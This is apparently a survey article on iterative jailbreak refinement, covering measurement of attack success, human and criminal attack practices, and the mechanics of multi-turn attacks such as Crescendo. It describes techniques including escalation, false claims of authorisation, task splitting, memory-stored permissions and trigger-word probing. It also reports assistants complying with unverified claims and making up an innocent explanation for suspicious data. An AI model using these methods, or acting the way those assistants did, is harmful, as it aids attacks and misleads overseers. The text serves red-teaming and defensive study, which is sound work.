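# Iterative prompt refinement in jailbreaking: how partial bypasses become reliable, and how this is measured and countered

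## What a jailbreak is, and what makes one partial or reliable

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI language model to produce output its safety training or filters are meant to prevent. Many jailbreaks at first work only partially or only on some attempts. Iterative prompt refinement means repeatedly rewriting the input based on the model's answers until it works more fully or more often. Attackers do this to get around a product's safeguards, while red teams do it in the owner's interest, to find weak points before others do. A chat model can give different answers to the same prompt, so it can be hard to tell whether a rewrite has improved anything.

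### How a chat model writes

A chat model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on its context, which consists of the developer's instructions, the user's messages, and the model's own replies, including the unfinished one. Software then turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the context, and runs the model again.

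A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of token i is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j. Suppose only two tokens can start a reply, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer, and the refusal token scores higher by 3. At T = 1 the answer token comes up about 4.7% of the time, and at T = 0.5 about 0.25% of the time. At T = 0 the software just picks the token with the highest score. The chosen token then becomes part of the context for every token after it.

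A model can refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 undisguised harmful requests to four small open models, repeating each one under twenty combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that fixes the random draws). A second language model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. Some of this variation is noise from the labelling and from hardware rounding, since 5% to 12% of requests changed label even at temperature zero. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group, while requests about self-harm were very stable.

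Any one prompt therefore has a success rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this rate the elicitation probability, meaning the chance that a reply sampled from a given query shows a given behaviour. It reports many queries whose elicitation probability is below 0.01 but above zero, including queries that the model nearly always refuses. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they gave 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. With one reply per request, their strictest automated scorer found no successes. With 100 replies per request and the wording unchanged, it found at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal reading by hand gave about 42%.

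### Refusal training and filters

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, describe the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model is trained to predict which answers people prefer, and further training pushes the chat model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A variant called direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains on pairs of better and worse answers. These methods change the probabilities described above so that a refusal becomes the likely continuation of a harmful request, which is a weaker safeguard than a rule that a program checks. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesise that such training suppresses harmful answers without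 excluding them.

Many products add filters, which are separate programs around the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) in its products. This system has two filters. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the model's reply as it appears and can block it partway through. The input filter can also catch prompts meant to disguise the reply from the output filter.

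A jailbreak against such a product has to pass the filters and also get a harmful answer out of the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the monitor does not flag it and a second model rates the reply as harmful when judged against the original, unrewritten request. The second condition matters for refinement because a rewrite can become so mild that it no longer asks for anything harmful, in which case getting an answer is not evidence of a jailbreak.

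*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a jailbreak attack as a transformation that takes a plain harmful request and returns a new prompt. This includes returning the request unchanged, so asking the plain question repeatedly becomes the baseline that any rewording has to beat.

The target model is the model being attacked or tested. A judge is the person or model that scores how far a reply meets the attack's goal. The query budget is the number of calls to the target that an attack may use. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of requests, that count as successes under a stated rule. The choice between attempts and requests can change the figure greatly. If a tester sends ten requests ten times each, and each request draws exactly one harmful answer, the rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by requests. Purpura and colleagues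 define the rate by attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the rates in jailbreak studies are usually shares of requests, despite the name.

### Four ways for a bypass to fall short

A partial bypass is a jailbreak that works but gives incomplete answers, succeeds only some of the time, works for only some requests, or soon stops working.

Completeness is the easiest of these to overlook, since a reply without a refusal looks like a success. Larsen found that 10.9% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies were partial answers and 5.9% complied fully. Some judges therefore grade replies on a scale. StrongREJECT, a widely used benchmark, gives a refusal zero. It rates any other reply from 1 to 5 for specificity (s) and from 1 to 5 for convincingness (c), and the score is (s + c − 2)/8. A reply rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores 0.5, which Nguyen and colleagues would not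 count as a success because their threshold requires a score above 0.5.

A bypass's success rate is how often it works when someone sends the identical prompt again in a fresh conversation. This is the elicitation probability applied to the jailbreak prompt. How high the rate must be for a bypass to count as reliable is a matter of choice. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, call a prompt reliably vulnerable for a model if the model fails to refuse it at least nine times in ten.

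Jailbreaks also differ in the range of requests they work for. Many are templates, fixed wording into which an attacker can insert any request. Some templates work for a wide range of requests and others only for the one their author had in mind. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, looks for what it calls universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably draw forbidden answers whatever the request. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring scheme for jailbreaks, rates how easily an attacker can redirect a technique to other subjects, separately from how many models and vendors the technique affects.

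Survival through model updates is the hardest of the four to study from outside. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tracks the popularity of public jailbreak prompts through 2023, using visitors' votes on a jailbreak-sharing website. Those votes reflect fashion as much as whether a prompt still worked. Chang and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, though not on real updates, by repeating the safety training of small models with the examples in a different order. Of the prompts that had worked at least nine times in ten, 75.0% still worked that often. When they also replaced the underlying model with one from a new training run on the same data, the figure fell to 60.9%. Part of the loss is probably noise, since each success rate is based on only twenty replies. The largest of these models had one billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial chat model, so the percentages are a rough guide at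 best. Survival also depends on who knows about the bypass. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) describes how his team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported attacks to OpenAI and Anthropic and worked with them on fixes.

A reliable bypass keeps working when someone repeats it in fresh conversations and on requests that its author did not tune it on. This definition covers only two of the four properties, so a reliable bypass can still produce poor answers or stop working at the next update.

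### Why a gain in one respect may not bring another

Refinement is harder to judge because the four properties often do not rise together. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It almost eliminated refusals but obtained almost no answers. The attack succeeded for 96.0% of requests under a judge that only looks for refusal phrases, but for 2.7% under the judge with StrongREJECT's instructions. When they read one model's 50 final replies, they found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English.

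Jailbroken models can also give less accurate answers, even when they make a real attempt. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbroke the models. This let the researchers check the answers exactly, which is difficult with truly harmful questions. Every jailbreak they tried got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy dropped by as much as 92%. The loss seems to shrink as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on Claude models. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, whereas Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making answers worse.

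How often a prompt works and how many requests it works for can also change independently. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the sampling settings of two Llama 2 models on 100 harmful requests, without any jailbreak wording. The average chance of success on a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. As the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from a practically zero chance to a slightly higher one. More requests therefore succeeded at least once over many tries, even though the typical attempt was no more likely to succeed than before.

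Chang and colleagues estimated how strong each of 91 templates was and how hard each of 300 requests was to refuse, then subtracted both effects from the results. Some templates still worked consistently better with certain requests on a given model than the two estimates predicted. Copies of the same underlying model shared these pairings much more than separately trained models did. An attacker who refines a template on one request may therefore be improving its fit with that request rather than its general strength, and will find that out only by trying other requests.

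### Why an evaluator needs to know which kind it is

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red teaming that looks for an existence proof from red teaming that produces a measurement. A single harmful answer is enough for an existence proof because it shows that the behaviour is possible, but it doesn't show whether the tester found a repeatable method or got lucky once.

Rare harmful answers are mainly a problem at scale. If a prompt yields a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a test of 100 tries will nearly always miss it, but a million uses will produce about a hundred such answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that testing one or a few replies per prompt can create a false sense of security. Jones and colleagues showed that evaluators can better estimate the risk at scale by extrapolating from the highest elicitation probabilities in a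 small test. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

A repeatable bypass is dangerous because somebody can use it on purpose. Davies stresses that carrying out a harmful process takes many exchanges with a model, so an attacker needs a bypass that works consistently. A reliable bypass also produces hardly any failures for the provider to notice. With a prompt that works one time in five, an attacker who needs ten answers should expect to make about fifty calls, and each of the forty failures could alert the provider.

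Testers can still find reliable jailbreaks, but the time and money required vary greatly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records universal jailbreaks in every system the institute tested. It also records a fortyfold increase in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The most expensive model to jailbreak cost more than a hundred times as much as the cheapest. For two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

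The two kinds of failure also need different fixes. A developer can reproduce a reliable bypass, train the model or its filters against it, and run it again to see whether the fix worked. These steps don't help much with a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tries. Running the prompt another few hundred times will usually produce no harmful answer whether or not the fix worked, and blocking that exact wording leaves every similar prompt with a small chance of producing one. The developer has to lower that probability across prompts, or catch harmful replies with a filter that reads the output regardless of the prompt.

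## How people refine a bypass by hand

There is little published evidence on how people refine jailbreaks by hand, and it comes from very different groups. Researchers have interviewed enthusiasts, recorded paid testers at work and, in 2026, studied chat logs from criminals' machines. The enthusiasts and testers often reworked their prompts patiently in response to the model's answers. The criminals mostly just claimed to have permission, which usually worked.

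### Interviews from the first weeks of ChatGPT

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who deliberately provoked language models into giving answers they weren't supposed to give. Most did it out of curiosity or for fun, and some for a living. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers invited participants to share their screens and attack a model live, since much of the skill is hard to put into words. They sorted what they saw and heard into 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

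Many of the techniques concern the wording of a prompt, such as putting a request into a story or writing in a formal style. Participants also managed repeated attempts by regenerating the reply to an unchanged prompt, changing the temperature, or abandoning a conversation and starting a new one. One participant explained the fresh start by saying that once werewolves appear in a story, they won't go away unless the writer undoes the conversation to a point before they appeared. The unwanted text is part of the context, so it affects every later reply.

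In what the study calls escalating, a person starts with a small request and asks for slightly more each time. One participant had tried many times to get a model to explain how to turn the whole world into paper clips, a scenario from a well-known thought experiment about AI. He started by asking how to get more paper clips and raised the quantity with each message. Another participant asked the model itself to compare its answer with what he had wanted and to suggest what he could have asked for instead.

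Most participants who were not professionals estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. They had no fixed stopping point and carried on until the output was good enough. Someone who wanted a funny screenshot to post online needed only one good reply, so many of these attacks probably ended well short of a reliable bypass. Most participants also kept no organised record of their prompts or the model's replies, although many thought they should.

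Inie and colleagues call the prompts fragile because they may stop working once the developer updates the model. Individual techniques went out of date sooner than the broader strategies behind them. During the study, participants saw some attacks stop working from one week to the next.

One participant borrowed terms from mathematical optimisation, speaking of gradient descent and of not getting stuck in local maxima. Gradient descent improves a solution through many small steps, each in the direction that helps most. A local maximum is a solution that no small change can improve, even though a better one exists further away. The comparison fits refinement well enough to revisit later, but only one participant used it. Participants more often described the model as a fortress with walls and back doors. Another participant compared the work to alchemy, in which people mix ingredients without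 knowing why the result works.

Inie and colleagues describe their findings as a snapshot of late 2022 and early 2023, and they report that many of the techniques no longer work on the most popular models. They wanted to map the range of practices, so they mostly avoided counting how many people used each technique. The study can therefore show that people refine prompts in a certain way, but not how common this is.

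### Paid testers with thirty minutes each

Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, produced a more controlled record in 2024. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues asked experienced testers to attack Llama 3 8B, a small open model, under four different defences. The resulting dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, contains 2,912 prompts across 537 successful conversations, or about five prompts per conversation.

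For the main experiment, Li and colleagues took 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. A tester had 30 minutes to get the model to fulfil one request, with no limit on the number of messages, and then rated the attempt as failed, partially successful or fully successful. If the attempt was partially successful, meaning that a harmful reply covered only some parts of the request, a second tester tried the same request without seeing the first tester's work. A human reviewer checked each full success, and OpenAI's GPT-4o made a final check.

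The testers succeeded on 51.7% to 87.9% of the requests, depending on the defence. Their successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and about 92% needed more than one message. Six automated attacks did much worse on the three defences where Li and colleagues ran both kinds of attack. Their combined success rates were 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3%, even though a request counted as broken if any of the six succeeded.

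The difference can't all be credited to refinement, because the automated attacks each used a single message, while the testers could hold a conversation and choose between three temperatures. Li and colleagues warn against a direct comparison. Testers also didn't have to repeat a successful attack in a fresh conversation or try it on another request. The dataset is good evidence that skilled people can turn a refusal into a full answer within half an hour, but it doesn't show how often these bypasses were reliable.

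Testers labelled each success with one main tactic, even if they had combined several. The labels come from a taxonomy that Scale AI developed during its commercial testing.

| Tactic | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Direct request | Asks for the harmful content plainly |
| Echoing | Asks the model to repeat, confirm or expand on a harmful statement in the prompt |
| Hidden intention streamline | Sends a series of messages that look harmless one by one but add up to a harmful request |
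| Injection | Supplies specific input to obtain a particular result in the reply |
| Obfuscation | Buries harmful content among harmless symbols, questions, synonyms or data |
| Output format | Asks for a particular format or style |
| Request framing | Gives the request a context that makes an answer more likely, such as fiction or an emergency |

Echoing is the category closest to reuse of the model's wording. In echoing, the tester writes the harmful statement and wants the model to repeat or develop it, whereas in reuse, the model writes something first and the attacker puts its words into a later prompt. Li and colleagues' example of echoing has elements of both. The tester asks for an article about a war, then twice asks the model to rewrite its own text with a new slant that the tester supplies.

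Li and colleagues don't report an overall share for echoing, but they chart the main tactics for each defence. Echoing appears to account for 3 of the 124 successes against the defence called RR, which would make it rare as a main tactic there. Testers may have used it more often in a supporting role, but each conversation has only one label, so the chart wouldn't show this.

Some testers' comments come closer to describing reuse of the model's replies. One tester often asked a model to describe its own thought processes and then based the attack on a piece of information in its answer, which seemed to make the model much more willing to comply. Another found a model readier to discuss harmful material once it had already done so "on its own terms". Both comments fit the idea that a model's earlier replies influence its later ones, which the next section examines. However, they are impressions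 from an optional survey. Li and colleagues also removed the models' replies before publishing the dataset, so outsiders can't use it to check how often testers borrowed the model's words.

### What a person learns from a reply

A single refusal reveals little because it may be due to chance. Comparing refusals across several prompts reveals more. The RR defense, for example, tends to turn replies into gibberish when the conversation touches on harmful subjects. Testers noticed that particular words triggered it. One tester asked simple questions to identify them, then started over without them.

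The way a model refuses also affects what people do next. With the DERTA defence, testers could often persuade the model to comply after it refused, so it made sense to continue the conversation. With the RR defence, a single gibberish reply ruined the rest of the conversation, and testers had to restart or go back to an earlier message. The LAT defence often cut replies off partway and then refused further questions. Attackers who see only the replies can easily misidentify the safeguard that stopped them. For example, they might attribute a cut-off reply to an output filter, but Li and colleagues had added no filters.

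A hedged answer addresses the subject but stays general or surrounds the content with warnings. It shows that the subject and framing don't trigger a refusal by themselves, so the person can keep the framing and ask for more detail or for a version without the warnings. Li and colleagues list removing disclaimers as a separate tactic. One tester found LAT more resistant to such edits than other models, so a hedged answer doesn't always lead to a full one.

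A partial answer narrows the problem further because it shows which parts of the request the model will answer. The rest may be missing because the safeguards caught it, or because the model doesn't know it, in which case more rewording won't help. One tester, who failed on only one request against DERTA, suspected that the model didn't have the information. A judge can also fail to notice that an answer is incomplete. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge replies from the automated attacks, it frequently accepted partial answers.

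People usually keep the wording that produced their best reply and change the rest. If they rewrote the whole prompt each time, they would lose whatever had worked and couldn't tell which change had made the difference. But this method is error-prone because a model's replies vary randomly. Suppose a prompt works 20% of the time and a rewrite works 40% of the time. If someone tries each once, both get the same result 56% of the time, only the rewrite works 32% of the time, and only the original works 12% of the time. So when just one of them works, it is the weaker original more than a quarter of the time. Someone who tests by hand and keeps no records will probably end up with some wording that does nothing, which may be one reason the process seems mysterious.

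A refusal can also lead people to ask for something else. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison quotes an account of a 2026 case in which researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to review code for security problems. When the model refused, the researchers asked it to fix the code instead, then turned the output into scripts that test the fixes, working by hand in several steps. The account's author argues that this was not a bypass, because fixing flaws and testing the fixes is everyday work for people who defend software. If she is right, the rewritten request was too mild to count as a jailbreak. Someone working by hand can easily miss this, because they judge each reply by its usefulness and may no longer compare it with the original request.

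### Prompt logs from criminals' machines

The interviews and the dataset both describe people who attacked models openly or with permission. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published an analysis of attackers who had no permission and no reason to be open. AI coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor log the user's prompts on the user's machine. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had exposed these logs online through their own security mistakes.

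Talos found that many attackers simply said they owned the equipment they wanted to attack. Others described the job as a hacking competition or as work for a bug bounty programme. The models usually complied without asking for proof. Some attackers split a harmful project into small tasks across several sessions and files, so that no single request looked dangerous. Talos saw the same pattern across models and platforms, and found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

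The logs do contain some back and forth after refusals. In one case, a model objected to a bulk-mailing project because the recipients had never signed up and the messages came close to phishing. The operator first disputed this on legal grounds, but the model held to its main objection. He then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of his own site. The model accepted this without evidence, dropped the objection and made up an innocent explanation for dataset names that pointed to other companies. This was a crude form of refinement, in which the operator worked out which claim would answer the objection and then made it.

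Persistence didn't always work. Another operator obtained a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic by saying that he wanted to test his own defences. When his later messages made the real purpose clearer, the model began to refuse, and it kept refusing even as he repeatedly insisted that the target devices were his own virtual machines. A Spanish-speaking operator spent a lot of time trying to get one model to attack apps on the messaging service Telegram, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work without objection. When such a model is available and capable enough, switching to it is easier than refining a prompt.

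Some attackers prepared their way around refusals in advance. A Russian-speaking fraudster saved a claim that he was authorised in the assistant's persistent memory, which the software adds to the context of every new session, so he didn't have to argue the point again each time. The operators of a hacking toolkit called Hephaestus divided their campaigns among more than a dozen specialised AI agents and gave them instructions in neutral language. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that the agents refused. These methods come closer to a reliable bypass than a lucky prompt does, because the attackers built them for repeated use. The logs don't show how much trial and error went into them.

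Models also responded inconsistently to similar claims. In one set of 64 sessions, an assistant refused to run an attack against a live website and asked for written authorisation. In other sessions it carried out password attacks after the operator briefly said that the site or server was his. Some novices got past a refusal just by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty. This inconsistency gives attackers good reason to rephrase a claim and try again, even without knowing why it might work.

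### How common careful refinement is

None of these samples can show what share of attackers refine their prompts carefully, because of how the researchers recruited participants. Inie and colleagues started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each of them to suggest others. This is a sensible way to find skilled practitioners, but it favours people who enjoy the puzzle and like to show their results. All the participants said they meant no harm. Someone who wanted a harmful answer quickly and didn't care to discuss how to get it was unlikely to appear in the sample.

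Li and colleagues also selected for persistence, in their case by paying experienced people to attack models with special defences and keeping only the successful attempts in the dataset. Even so, direct request appears to be the main tactic in 111 of the 211 successes against DERTA, and one tester advised trying it before anything more roundabout. Skilled testers therefore don't always need elaborate wording, and they refine their prompts when a plain request fails.

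The criminals' logs have the opposite bias, because attackers who leave their files exposed online are probably less careful than those who don't, and may also be less careful with their prompts. Talos describes its material only as a "significant corpus" and doesn't give the share of attackers who used each method. Its finding that simple claims worked "most of the time" is therefore a researcher's overall judgement of the logs that happened to become available.

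Because the logs are about hacking, they are also weak evidence about subjects where models have stronger safeguards. Security professionals legitimately ask for many of the same things as criminals, so a claim of permission is plausible and hard for a model to check. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that this puts the models "in a tough spot", because they have to support people who test systems for a living. A simple claim of permission may be much less effective in a request for help with a biological weapon. AISI found that jailbreaks for biological misuse took experts far longer on a newer model, which is consistent with this.

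They also can't show what these attackers would do if simple claims stopped working. An attacker whose first claim works has no reason to refine it, so a lack of refinement may reflect weak safeguards as much as a lack of skill or patience. The few attackers who did meet firm resistance argued at length, gave up on part of the task or changed models. Stronger safeguards would probably lead more attackers to refine their prompts, although the availability of uncensored models would limit this effect.

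Press reports confirm that more committed jailbreakers exist. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, describes a Russian-speaking actor known as Trim who built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. A seller has customers to satisfy, and so has more reason than a hobbyist to want a bypass that keeps working. LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»* retells an interview with Valen Tagliabue, a professional jailbreaker who spends hours manipulating a model with flattery, pressure and confusion, then reports what he finds to the developer. To Vima's *Ποιοι είναι οι AI jailbreakers* (2026) mentions a group of nearly 9,000 people who share techniques, and a public contest, HackAPrompt, that drew 30,000 people within a year. Interest is wide, but people can join a group or enter a contest without refining a prompt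 carefully. The contest's goal was also artificial, because entrants nearly always had to make the model output one fixed sentence.

Conversations from ordinary users would avoid some of these problems. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by Jiang and colleagues, collects jailbreak tactics from such conversations, without asking people to remember what they did or paying them to attack. But a collection of tactics doesn't show what share of users refine their prompts. To measure that, researchers would need complete conversations, including the failed ones, and a way to link one person's attempts across sessions. Without such links, an attacker who restarts conversations or splits work across sessions, as those in the Talos logs did, would look like several people who each tried once.

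## Why a model's own words affect what it says next

A chat model's earlier replies are part of its context, so they can make it more or less likely to refuse the next request. Many attackers and testers have noticed this, and some exploit it by building each message on the previous answer. There is good evidence that the text already in a conversation changes what a model writes next, but very little that repeating the model's exact words helps.

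### Four possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that a language model first learns to predict the next token in ordinary text, which tends to continue as it began. A page with several swear words will probably contain another. If a conversation already contains material close to what an attacker wants, more of the same becomes a likely continuation, no matter who wrote that material.

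Another explanation is that the model's own wording may be less likely to set off a refusal when an attacker repeats it in the next message. The model usually gave a fairly high probability to a phrase it has just written. An outsider's phrase for the same thing may be less probable, and may also look more like the blunt requests used in refusal training. Only this explanation would make reusing the model's wording a useful tactic in itself.

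Complying once may also make a model more likely to comply again. One of Scale AI's testers found that a model discussed harmful material more readily after it had already done so. People who agree to a small request similarly become more likely to agree to a larger one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) compare their attack to this effect in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. A model can show this pattern without any drive to be consistent, because when the assistant in a transcript has answered every question so far, the most natural continuation is another answer.

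Finally, the topic may have drifted. Each message moves the conversation a little, until the last request needs only a few harmless words because the context supplies the rest. If refusal training mostly taught the model to react to explicit wording, the model has little to react to in that request.

A typical multi-turn attack stays on one subject, gets an answer each time and refers back to those answers, so all four explanations predict that it will work. Researchers have to change one of these features and keep the others fixed to tell the explanations apart.

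### Measuring the effect of earlier messages

Russinovich and his co-authors at Microsoft call their attack Crescendo. It starts with a harmless question and escalates, as some of Inie and colleagues' participants did, and it refers to the model's previous reply instead of spelling out the goal. To find out why it works, they studied Llama 2 70B, with swearing as the forbidden output. They used this 2023 model because it is open, which lets researchers read the probability of each token directly.

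The researchers first used text that the model had not written. They measured the probability that the model would continue a friendly sentence with a particular swear word, then added more and more aggressive sentences to the context. The probability rose as they did so.

The main experiment used a three-message conversation. The first message asked for background on swearing in general, and the second for background on one swear word. The third asked for a paragraph containing that word, but referred to it only with a pronoun. Llama 2 70B tends to open a refusal with "I" and an answer with "Sure", so the researchers used the probability of "Sure" as the chance of success.

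| Messages sent | Chance of success for the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First, second | 99.99% |
| Second, third | 17.3% |
| First, second, third | 99.9% |
| First, second, third with the word identified | under 1% |

The first message made a large difference, although it was the furthest from the goal. Without it, the third message usually failed, even though the model had just answered the second. This counts against the idea that any earlier compliance is enough. Two earlier answers were enough, but Russinovich and colleagues didn't test whether two answers on an unrelated subject would have worked as well.

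The last two rows are the most informative comparison, because only the final message differs. Continuation and a record of compliance can't explain the drop from near certainty to almost zero, since the earlier conversation is the same. Topic drift can, because the message with the pronoun looks harmless by itself, while the other makes the request explicit. The researchers present this as an advantage of relying on the model's output instead of stating the task.

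However, the failed version identified the word with a term from the user's previous message, so repeating language from the conversation verbatim was not enough.

Russinovich and colleagues also shortened the model's last reply to its first sentence, then restored the rest one sentence at a time. The third message became more likely to succeed as the reply grew, except where a sentence noted that the word was controversial. One sentence had more influence than the others, but when the researchers removed it, the probability of success still rose to 100%. The effect seems to come from the reply as a whole rather than from a key phrase. The exception for the sentence about controversy suggests that a model's own words can also hinder an attacker, which may be one reason some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed abandoned conversations that had gone wrong.

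All these figures come from one model and a mild task, and the main experiment measures only the first word of the reply. A reply that opens with "Sure" can still be useless, so the 99.9% is not a success rate for complete answers. It also provides no evidence about more dangerous requests.

### What changes inside the model

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the Crescendo paper, examines what happens inside a model during a Crescendo attack. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called representations, which later steps of the computation use. The study examined these in Llama 3 8B and in a version with the RR defence, which Scale AI's testers had also faced. RR trains the model to represent harmful exchanges very differently from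 the original model, which disrupts the reply.

The researchers collected 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful exchanges, each with one prompt and one reply. For each model, they trained a small classifier to tell from a token's representation whether the token came from a harmless or a harmful reply. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on tokens held out from training.

They then carried out five successful Crescendo attacks by hand and applied the classifiers to the final replies. They kept each reply fixed and varied how much of the earlier conversation the model could read, so any change in the result had to come from the context.

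As the researchers included more of the conversation, the classifiers tended to label fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. In four of the five conversations, the share dropped sharply with the first added exchange. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the share rose considerably. The models apparently represented the same harmful text as more ordinary when it came at the end of a gradual conversation. This supports the topic drift explanation, and it may explain why a defence built around single prompts works poorly against Crescendo. In automated runs, Crescendo succeeded against the RR model 54.2% of the time, whereas the defence's developers had reduced the average success rate of a range of single-prompt attacks to 3.8%.

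Chat software adds hidden tags that show whether the user or the assistant wrote each part of a conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the assistant's tags by putting the whole conversation into a single user message. The classifier results were nearly identical, and the models generally still gave the harmful answer. So labeling a passage as the model's doesn't seem to give it more influence. The test can't rule out an effect from the model's phrasing, though, because the passages still contained it.

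In the other test, the researchers hid the model's earlier replies from the computation of the final one and left the user's messages visible. In some conversations, the share of tokens labelled harmful went up, so the earlier replies had been making the final one look more ordinary. In others, the share changed much less, and the researchers suspect that the user's messages had most of the influence there. Five conversations are too few to show when the earlier replies matter.

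Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers, which were trained on single exchanges, may partly detect the difference between a single exchange and a long conversation. The researchers also seem to have split their data by token, which would put tokens from the same reply in both the training and test sets and make the classifiers look more accurate than they are. Even a perfect classifier would show only that the change in representation accompanies the jailbreak, not that the change causes it.

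Other jailbreaks may work differently inside the model. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) made 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 attack methods and trained classifiers to predict from the model's representation of a prompt whether the attempt would succeed. On kinds of attack in their training data, the classifiers were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for two others, but on new kinds their accuracy typically averaged less than 70% and was often worse than guessing. The study used only single-prompt attacks, so it doesn't test Crescendo, but it does give reason to doubt that one internal change explains every attack.

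### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

The cleanest evidence that a model's earlier answers affect its next one comes from a simple addition task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list that paired common English words with numbers. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. They marked each new step correct if the model properly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors didn't automatically make later answers count as wrong.

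Even with an error-free history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, probably because the context had become so long. Accuracy fell further the more errors the history contained, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to predict likely text, since another mistake is a likely continuation of a record full of mistakes.

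Larger models were no less prone to it, but recent thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were not affected. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes an even simpler task, in which the model adds one to a written counter at each step. The counter stayed accurate where the running total had not, so the difficulty of each step probably matters too.

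By analogy, a history of compliance could lead to more compliance, and a history of refusals to more refusals. The researchers supplied the errors in this experiment, but the errors still affected the models. That agrees with the test in which Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the assistant's tags. In both cases, the content of the context seems to matter more than who wrote it. The analogy is limited because developers train models specifically against harmful answers, and nothing comparable opposes errors in the arithmetic task.

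### Conversation compared with extra attempts

A conversation gives an attacker several chances to succeed, and this alone could explain much of its advantage over a single prompt. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) compares multi-turn attacks with repeated single-prompt attacks and argues that conversation adds little beyond the extra attempts.

The objection is serious because a prompt that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. A ten-message attack that succeeds on 65% of requests would then be no better than sending that prompt in ten fresh conversations.

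Comparisons between the two kinds of attack often leave this out. *M2S* (2025), for instance, contrasts the success of Scale AI's human testers with that of automated single prompts, although the two took different amounts of effort.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much five automated multi-turn attacks depend on their query budgets, using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and four target models. The larger budget allowed up to 50 messages and kept each attack's original settings. The smaller one allowed ten messages, with no more than three retries per turn and no restarts.

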